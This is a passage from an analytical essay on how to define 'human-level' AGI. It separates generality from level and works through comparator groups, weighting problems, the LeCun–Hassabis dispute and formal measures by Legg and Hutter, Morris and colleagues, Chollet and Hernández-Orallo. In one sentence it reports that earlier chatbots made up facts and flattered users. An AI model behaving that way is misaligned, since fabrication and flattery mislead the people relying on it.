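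This criticism is right about the percentages but doesn't affect the definition of AGI as a score of 100 percent, because a system with full marks for everything scores 100 under any weighting. The weights change only partial scores, including Khoja's threshold of 95, which a system could reach while missing half of its long-term memory points.

Taking the list of abilities from a typical human creates a more serious difficulty. A blind historian would lose most of the ten points for visual processing and more for visual working memory, yet nobody would deny that the historian has general intelligence. Something similar may happen to machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when given the original pictures. The top models gained between 15 and 40 points when given the same problems as text, which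 put them ahead of most people. Their lower scores on the pictures were therefore partly due to poor vision. The AGI score measures how fully a system matches a human profile, so a system with general intelligence but different senses could score well below 100.

### Median human level as a minimum

Genewein and colleagues deliberately use a looser definition. They describe an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human or, more concretely, as performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Their subject is the transition from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), and they treat intelligence as a continuum, drawing on a formal measure that Legg developed with Marcus Hutter. For that purpose, they need a large gap between AGI and ASI but not an exact threshold for AGI.

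Under the definition Genewein and colleagues propose, a system must reach the human median on most tasks, so it qualifies only when the slowest to develop of the abilities it needs is good enough. AI models already exceed people in many respects, and their strong abilities will probably keep improving while the weak ones catch up. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks."

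Under this definition, "human-level" describes the minimum a system must reach across most tasks, not its typical performance. The phrase "roughly as intelligent as a single human" can mislead readers into picturing a system with average human ability at everything. This use of the term is legitimate because the report states the definition and explains what follows from it, but a headline using the same words would lack that explanation.

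### Which humans?

The main objection to all these definitions is that people differ greatly. For example, three people with one specialty each could be scored out of ten.

| | Surgery | Translation | Roofing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Translator | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Roofer | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Median for each skill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best for each skill | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

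A machine that scores 2 in every skill beats the median in all three, so it is above human level if the comparator is the median for each skill, even though its average is lower than that of every person in the group. A machine that scores 8 in every skill has more than twice the average of any of them, but it is below human level if the comparator is the best person for each skill, because it loses to the specialist each time.

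The example also shows that "as intelligent as a single human" and "median human level on most tasks" are different standards. They are similar for skills nearly everyone practices, such as following a conversation. They differ widely for specialized skills, because most adults have learned at least one specialty, but only a minority of people have learned any particular one.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds the median person an uninteresting rival for AI because employers hire people who specialize in the job, not randomly selected humans. AI models can already win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which most humans can't. Todd notes that an earlier Google DeepMind scheme for grading AGI compares systems with skilled people. Even a carefully worded definition can switch from one comparison group to another. Genewein and colleagues equate their own "median human-level" with that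 scheme's "Competent AGI" grade, although the median person, unlike the median *skilled* person, cannot translate from Finnish at all.

Expert level is a much higher standard. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no better, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. OpenAI's charter sets a standard close to this, since outperforming humans at most valuable work means outperforming the people trained to do it. A machine could therefore count as AGI at Google DeepMind but not under OpenAI's charter, and reach superintelligence only when it was close to meeting the charter's standard for AGI.

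Some definitions go further and can require more than any one person can do. The definition in *Learning to Play*, a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, could mean any task that one ordinary human can perform. It could also mean any task that at least one human can perform, in which case the machine must have the abilities of every human. A 2017 survey definition, quoted in the EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence*, requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". No person has ever met such a standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly decline to use a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills.

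These high standards have a partial defense. MIRI doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, and called the test a bit unfair for that reason. But it thought many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams given a lifetime to train for each. On this view, machines should be compared with what a person could learn, because what any one person has learned understates human generality. A machine that never sleeps and forgets almost nothing could presumably train for each job in turn.

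The well-educated adult looks like a reasonable compromise, though the comparator is really an idealized person, made precise only by a list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several families of AGI definitions and gives the family that uses this comparator high marks for stating it precisely, which seems generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree is not enough. Their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and calculus, and there are also tests of rhythm and musical judgment. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss some of these.

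### Fixing the comparator and the date

Human performance is also a moving target, as Genewein and colleagues put it, because better education, textbooks and technology make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To rule this out, the report ties AGI to "today's humans". Its bar for ASI is more specific. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010.

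A definition of "human-level" that fixes the group of people, the date and the tools answers much of the objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, which dismisses the term as a sociological comparison. The paper says that a well-formed claim about AGI needs a family of tasks, a rule for how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. A list of tests, their weights, a pass mark taken from a stated group of people, and the conditions for taking the tests would supply most of this. The comparison is still sociological in the sense that it depends on facts about a population, but so are the growth charts that doctors routinely use for children.

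*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that humans would not count as general under any formal definition, because their abilities fit a narrow set of natural and cultural conditions and they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Using a fixed comparator does not answer this argument. If it is right, matching human performance does not prove that a system is general in the formal sense. Defenders of a human standard can accept this if they claim only that a system has a human's range of abilities at a human's level, and not that they have defined general intelligence itself.

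Fixing the date also creates a problem, because the two best reasons for using a human yardstick require different comparators. Researchers tracking progress need one that stays the same, so that scores from different years are comparable. People forecasting jobs and wages need one that is updated, because a machine competes with the workers of its own time, who may be using AI themselves. A machine that outperforms an accountant from 2010 might still add little to the work of an accountant in 2026 who already has good software.

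## The case that neither is a single quantity

A fixed list of tests and a fixed group of people can make "human-level" precise, but someone still has to choose the tests and decide how much each counts. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that no choice of tests and weights is the right one. If they are correct, splitting "human-level AGI" into generality and level isn't enough, because a single number can't express either.

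### One line from narrow AI to superintelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places every mind on one line. Narrow AI is below people, AGI is roughly level with them, and superintelligence is above. The model doesn't require steady progress, since even a forecast of an "intelligence explosion" assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow very quickly.

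The model places Deep Blue below people on the line because it is narrow, even though it beat the world chess champion. A system's place on the line therefore depends on both its generality and its level, and nobody has stated how much each counts.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human level a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it when machines catch up, as they did after machines mastered chess. A definition with fixed tests avoids that problem. They call it unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being worse than humans at tasks such as spelling, and nobody uses apes as the standard. The usual reply is that machines will compete with human workers, not with apes. That is a good reason to treat human level as an economic milestone, but it doesn't make it a measure of generality.

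Vagueness is harder to fix, because any overall score depends on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any scoring model, another that is about as plausible will give a very different answer. Some invented scores out of ten show how this can happen. The "office" weights below give 40 percent each to mathematics and writing and 10 percent each to the other two skills, and the "household" weights do the reverse.

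| | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Manual skill | Equal weights | Office weights | Household weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The AI is slightly above human level with equal weights, far above it with office weights and well below it with household weights. Generality has a similar problem, because the number of things a system can do depends on how we divide them up. If we split mathematics into forty branches and leave manual skill as one item, a program that does only mathematics will cover most of the list.

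But the chimpanzee can't overtake the person under any weights, because it doesn't beat the person at anything in the table. Real chimpanzees do beat us at some things, such as climbing, so a scorer could reverse the order by giving climbing nearly all the weight, but few people would find that plausible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept such a comparison when they write that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". Their argument rules out a precise ranking of all minds, but it still allows many rough comparisons.

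A single scale would be easier to defend if one measurable capacity lay behind performance in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. They see no reason why picking out objects in a cluttered room should depend on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show that they match people overall. At best, the link between solving puzzles and coping with the world holds within one species. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that labor markets and politics have always influenced what intelligence tests measure and reward, and they conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

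### Are humans general at all?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his main argument, that people seem general to themselves because they can only consider the problems they can imagine, and there are many others. LeCun also pointed to chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

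Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the reply. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general" because, in theory, such an architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

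LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general: an educated adult can do many different things, and people can train for nearly any job, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both circular, since each defines generality by what humans do and then uses humans as the model of it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the greatest human chess player ever but plays poorly compared with ordinary modern software. They add that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

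The two sides are partly talking about different things. Carlsen's weakness against computers is a matter of level. It doesn't count against human generality, because he can play chess and also learn to cook or speak Norwegian. The invention of chess is evidence about range, and Hassabis has the better example on range.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker. A home computer from 1991 was also an approximate Turing machine, but it had no general intelligence, because being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to find the right one. Hassabis does claim that brains can *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger property, but his claim assumes unlimited resources. LeCun and his co-authors are right that no real mind has them.

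Their "tiny sliver" is accurate too, but it proves little. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules just for turning ten yes-or-no facts into a single yes or no, because the facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways and a rule can give either answer to each combination. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers. No physical mind could learn more than a negligible share of them, so a human, a chimpanzee and a superintelligence would all score about zero, and we couldn't use the scores to determine whether they differ.

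LeCun's argument also depends on a premise that Hassabis didn't challenge. On the podcast, LeCun said the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because it is "really designed to designate human-level intelligence". If we accept that premise, we can infer from human specialization that general intelligence is an illusion. Otherwise, human specialization shows only that humans are not perfectly general, and therefore that human level is a poor definition of generality.

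The paper proposes a replacement goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The paper measures this by how fast a system learns new skills, so testers don't need to examine every skill it already has. But a system might learn a new language in a minute and never learn to juggle, so an overall speed still requires a list of skills and a weight for each. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. SAI also requires a wider range of skills than any human has, so it is still a very strong form of generality, despite its different name.

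### Why "no free lunch" doesn't settle it

LeCun and his co-authors also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, as François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural-network software, did in a 2017 essay. As Chollet put it, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and argued that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus.

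Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, and uses coin flips to explain why. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads are as likely to be followed by a tail as by another head. The past is then no guide to the future, and every method of prediction is right half the time on average. The theorem holds because it counts all these sequences equally.

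The world we live in has patterns, though, and some methods can exploit many more of them than others. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple method that learns from experience. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule starts with no information about which way the coin leans and estimates this from the flips.

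The table compares three methods by how often they would guess correctly in the long run. The first always guesses heads. The second guesses whichever side Laplace's rule favors. The third does the same but also looks for repeating patterns, as people do.

| Method | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
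| Always heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule plus patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each method does at least as well as the one above it in every column, and better in at least one. We can therefore rank the three by generality in these environments without deciding how much each environment matters. MIRI calls this an informal ordering and ranks Solomonoff induction highest. That method can learn any sequence that a short program could generate, but no real computer can run it.

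A specialist still has an advantage at the beginning. Someone who knows in advance that a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time will do better on the first few flips than someone who must learn it. This advantage is small and soon disappears, but it can be much larger in a harder domain. The SAI paper gives the example of AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that task. Generality can therefore be a disadvantage, but the theorem doesn't determine how large the disadvantage is in any real case.

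Some writers also disagree about which environments count. MIRI notes that people can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't, because human methods of learning about the world still work there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply in effect that humans function in very few places, and that almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Both descriptions are accurate. A person dropped into the deep sea soon dies, but people have built submarines. Humans look narrow if the test is surviving a sudden change of surroundings, and much broader if the test allows time to study the new place and make tools for it. Since general intelligence is a capacity to learn, the second test is closer to what the term means.

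### A problem that no general mind can solve

Even with time and tools, no mind could solve certain problems, such as recovering a random string of 1,000 ones and zeros from the fingerprint that a secure hash function makes of it. The string has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values (about 10³⁰¹), too many for any computer that fits in the universe to try. A one-line program that stores the answer beats every possible superintelligence at this problem, unless the superintelligence can look inside the program or trick someone into revealing the answer.

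So no mind is perfectly general, and minds seem to lie on a continuum. But the range of things humans can learn can still be remarkable compared with what chimpanzees can learn. Skeptics sometimes conclude otherwise, which is an example of the continuum fallacy. A billionaire is much richer than a beggar, even though no exact sum makes a person rich and nobody owns all the money in the world.

A continuum doesn't imply gradual movement along it either. Wealth comes in small units, yet a lottery winner can become rich overnight. Similarly, an AI might gain a few central abilities and suddenly be able to learn many more things. Whether that will happen is an empirical question, and the lack of a sharp line between narrow and general intelligence is no evidence either way.

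Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid the worst version of the fallacy. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they treat it as a matter of degree. But they recommend abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, partly because there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". The lack of a sharp break is a good reason not to announce a precise date on which AI became general, but it doesn't justify giving up the distinction between a chess program and a system that can discuss chess, law and cooking.

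### Superintelligence without a human-level stage

Giving up the single scale further weakens the idea that AGI and human-level AI are the same thing. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) defines a general intelligence as one that combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs, octopuses and chatbots all qualify. She defines "strict AGI" as a system whose behavior on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. By these definitions, general intelligence that isn't human-level already exists, although her bar for general intelligence is far lower than one that only humans have met.

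Schneider calls the chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They could draw on much of the internet to answer a question, but they also made up facts and flattered their users. The paper dates from January 2025, and chatbots have improved a great deal since, but its argument doesn't depend on those faults. Even if developers fixed them all, the systems would still have abilities no human has, and they would have to lose these to become strict AGI. No developer has a reason to remove those abilities just to satisfy a definition, so Schneider concludes that AI could reach superintelligence without ever being strict AGI.

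The savant category still depends on the contrast between narrow and general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a savant system as one with some abilities below the strict-AGI standard and at least one above it. A pocket calculator fits that description, but Schneider clearly means something broader and contrasts chatbots with "calculator-like" intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that AI can skip strict AGI, but they argue that if intelligence lay on one line, a system that rose smoothly from below human level to above it would have to pass through human level overall, even with an unusual mix of strengths. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where hikers may take different paths but all pass the three-quarter mark. They reject the comparison for real minds because intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

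Suppose a person scores 5 in each of two abilities, and an AI starts at 0 in both. The AI's first score rises to 10 while its second reaches only 2, and then the second slowly rises to 10. The AI ends up far above the person, but it never scores 5 in both abilities at the same time. When its scores are 10 and 2, its weighted average equals the person's if the first ability has a weight of 3/8, because (3/8 × 10) + (5/8 × 2) = 5. If the first ability has a higher weight, the AI has already passed human level, and if it has a lower weight, the AI has yet to reach it. Two observers who agree on every test result could therefore date "human-level AI" years apart because they weight the abilities differently.

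A definition can avoid weights by requiring the AI to match the person in every ability, which here means scoring 10 and 5. The AI then clearly reaches human level on the date its last weakness disappears. But it might have been general, able to learn a wide range of tasks, long before that date.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest describing intelligence as "familiar" or "strange" instead, according to how closely it resembles human intelligence. These terms compare a system with humans without saying which is smarter. A system can be familiar in how it behaves or in how it works. Image classifiers, for example, often assign the same labels that people do, but changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make them badly wrong. In experiments in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't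 see. Their mistakes seem absurd by human standards, as our susceptibility to optical illusions might by a machine's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this to mean that neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result can show whether a system has general intelligence. They are right about isolated errors, but many failures across unrelated tasks would be evidence against general intelligence, because general intelligence is supposed to be broad.

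## Can generality be measured separately from level?

Many formal measures of intelligence combine generality and level into one number, so they can't show whether a system is high in one and low in the other.

### One weighted sum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine and wouldn't depend on human tests. They compared definitions from psychologists and settled on a common core: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a sum:

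$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.
- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1.
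- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. A sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

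The measure rewards breadth. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learning program that only records which actions worked in the past scores higher. But the sum doesn't show how much of a score comes from breadth. Suppose there were only four environments, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

| Agent | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Weight 1/8 | Sum |
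|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Narrow and strong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fails only in the simplest environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who knew only the total could not tell these agents apart. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but very different agents can still have the same total.

The definition is also hard to turn into a test because no program can calculate $K$ exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The scale has no mark for human level either. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how high people would score, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

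### A grid with two axes

Legg also co-wrote a proposal that separates the two properties. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts performance on one axis of a grid and generality on the other. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below show how the paper classified systems in September 2023.

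| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
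| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

On a single scale, Deep Blue would have to rank above or below the 2023 version of ChatGPT. In the grid, Deep Blue is three levels higher in performance but still narrow, which seems right.

The performance scale still depends on comparison with people, though. From the Competent level upward, testers would compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means literate adults who are fluent in English. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the grid full credit for making generality an explicit axis, but only partial credit for precision, because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail.

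The axes are also not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's breadth depends on the target. They judged that the language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics. The same models were therefore general at the Emerging level but narrow at the Competent level, and the full grid lists leading language models in both places.

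The grid may have no place for the weak general mind from Arbital's argument. The grid includes general systems that are weaker than professionals, but its lowest level for general AI is that of an unskilled human. A machine that could learn nearly anything but did all of it worse than an unskilled person would have no cell.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up generality, whether any of them are required, and what share of them a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people have gaps in their abilities too. Their grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on this grid and defines several levels of generality for AI agents.

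### Efficiency at learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. Developers who know a task in advance can buy almost any level of skill at it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope, the formula is

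$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of $C$. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the solution goes beyond what the training and the system's initial knowledge contain.

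Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with a generalization difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2, but one needed 0.1 units of experience and the other needed 0.4. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second. The faster learner scores twice as high, although a test of final skill would show no difference. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the exact quantities depend on shortest possible programs, so testers can only approximate them. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, a series that now includes ARC-AGI-3, with this idea of learning efficiency in mind.

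*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. Another difficulty is that Chollet separates learning from skill, not generality from level. Efficiency is itself a level, since it measures how well a system learns. Breadth enters the formula only through the scope of tasks, and the formula averages over that scope, so a system that learns half the tasks very well and the rest slowly can tie with one that learns them all fairly well.

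Chollet also rejects measuring every mind on one absolute scale. He says a human frame of reference is necessary because tasks that matter to people are the only scope we can meaningfully study at present. But he describes how AI systems could extend across that scope and gradually generalize better within it until they match people. Such a system could cover the range of human tasks before it reached human level.

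### Success plotted against difficulty

Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity, but noted that complexity isn't the same as difficulty. An intricate environment is easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, base their measure on difficulty. Every agent with limited resources fails at some level of difficulty. They call an agent fully general if it can do all the tasks up to that level, however low it is.

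They illustrate the idea with two imaginary agents that answer 24 questions and have the same average score, 0.625. Agent A gets some questions right in each of six groups, while agent B fails two groups completely. A looks more general from the group scores alone, because its scores vary much less between groups (a variance of 0.016, against 0.203 for B). But B looks more general once we know how difficult the questions are. The two groups it fails contain hard questions, and it does consistently well on the easy ones, while A makes mistakes at every difficulty and gets everything wrong in one subject.

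The formal measure starts from a success curve. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Capability is measured in units of difficulty and shows roughly how difficult a task the agent can complete. An average score can't show this, because it rises or falls with the number of easy questions the tester includes.

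The next quantity, $M$, is larger when the agent's successes are on harder tasks:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Now take an agent that solves everything up to difficulty $c$ and nothing beyond. Its capability is $c$ and its $M$ is $c^2/2$, so $2M = \Psi^2$. No other curve with the same area has a smaller $M$, because $\psi$ can't go above 1 and this agent's successes are already packed as tightly as possible at the easy end. For every other curve, $2M$ is greater than $\Psi^2$. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the square root of the difference, which brings it back to units of difficulty, and call the result spread. Generality is its reciprocal:

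$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The table applies these formulas to five imaginary agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generalist | Everything up to 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Weak and patchy | 30% of tasks at every difficulty | 3 | 15 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Idealized human | Everything up to 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 | Infinite |
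| Specialist in hard tasks | Everything above 4, nothing below | 6 | 42 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Strong and patchy | 80% of tasks at every difficulty | 8 | 40 | 4 | 0.25 |

For the strong and patchy agent, $M$ is 0.8 × 10²/2 = 40, and the spread is √(80 − 64) = 4. This agent is more capable than the idealized human but less general. The weak generalist is fully general but below human level. Its description is coherent even if nobody ever builds such a system, and we can calculate both of its numbers without comparing it with a person.

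The idealized human and the specialist also have the same capability, and both would score 60 percent on a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty. Their difference in generality matters to anyone who has to rely on them. If a fully general agent solves a task, it will also solve every easier task, but the specialist's success at difficulty 9 doesn't show whether it can solve tasks at difficulty 1.

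The formula for spread matters too. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) recommends this kind of measure for language models and correctly points out that agents with different success curves can have the same average. But it calculates the squared spread as $\int (h - \bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks an agent solves. This formula gives the weak generalist a spread of 1.5 and the idealized human a spread of 4.2. The human comes out as less general only because it solves more, so the measure still depends on level.

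### What the experiments found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, animals and machines. To compare results across tests, they use a normalized generality score from −1 to +1. An agent that solves every task up to its limit of difficulty gets +1, one that does equally well at every difficulty gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

In one test, 496 people worked through 23 mazes, looking for the route in each that collected the most yellow dots. The difficulty of a maze depended on features such as its size and the number of steps. Average generality was 0.31, and its correlation with capability was 0.03, so good maze solvers were about as general as poor ones. About 13 percent of participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. A conventional factor analysis found no strong common factor, since no factor explained more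 than about 12 percent of the variation. Some individuals were still very general, but the g factor could not have shown this because it describes a whole population.

In the letter-series test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to work out the next or missing letter in each series. The researchers based a series' difficulty on the computation needed to generate it. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on such steps but failed simple series built on other patterns. The two programs are real examples of high capability with limited generality, though only on one kind of puzzle.

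Object recognition gave a very different result. Humans, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Generality and capability had a correlation of 0.92, and humans came first on both. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design alone may have produced this correlation. The pictures varied little in difficulty, so an agent that did well on nearly all of them would automatically have a curve close to a perfect step. The correlation also rests on just eight groups of test takers.

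| Test | Who took it | Basis of difficulty | Average normalized generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Humans | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | Humans and programs | Computation needed | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | Humans, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the picture | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odors | Rats | Number of odors | 0.28 | 0.16 |
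| Classifying irises | Programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises | Programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess, Reykjavik 2005 | Programs | Opponent's final score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Chess, Leiden 2015 | Programs | Opponent's final score | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Atari games | Programs and a human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
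| Atari games | Programs and a human reference | Ranking of all scores | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games | Programs | Ranking of all scores | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | Orangutans | Ranking of all scores | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference distribution of scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The figures for Leiden are probably a misprint. They are identical to those for the letter series, and they put average generality lower at Leiden than at Reykjavik, while the accompanying text puts it higher.

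Nine of the thirteen correlations between capability and generality lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so in most of these tests an agent's capability was almost no help in predicting its generality. The researchers were partly looking for a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that the g factor is weaker in abler groups. If this carried over to their measure, generality would fall as capability rose. Only one of the two iris analyses showed a clear fall.

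### General at what?

A person with perfect generality on the mazes is a perfectly consistent maze solver. We can't infer from the maze data whether that person could also learn chemistry. The same limit applies to most of the table, because each test covers one kind of task or a few related ones.

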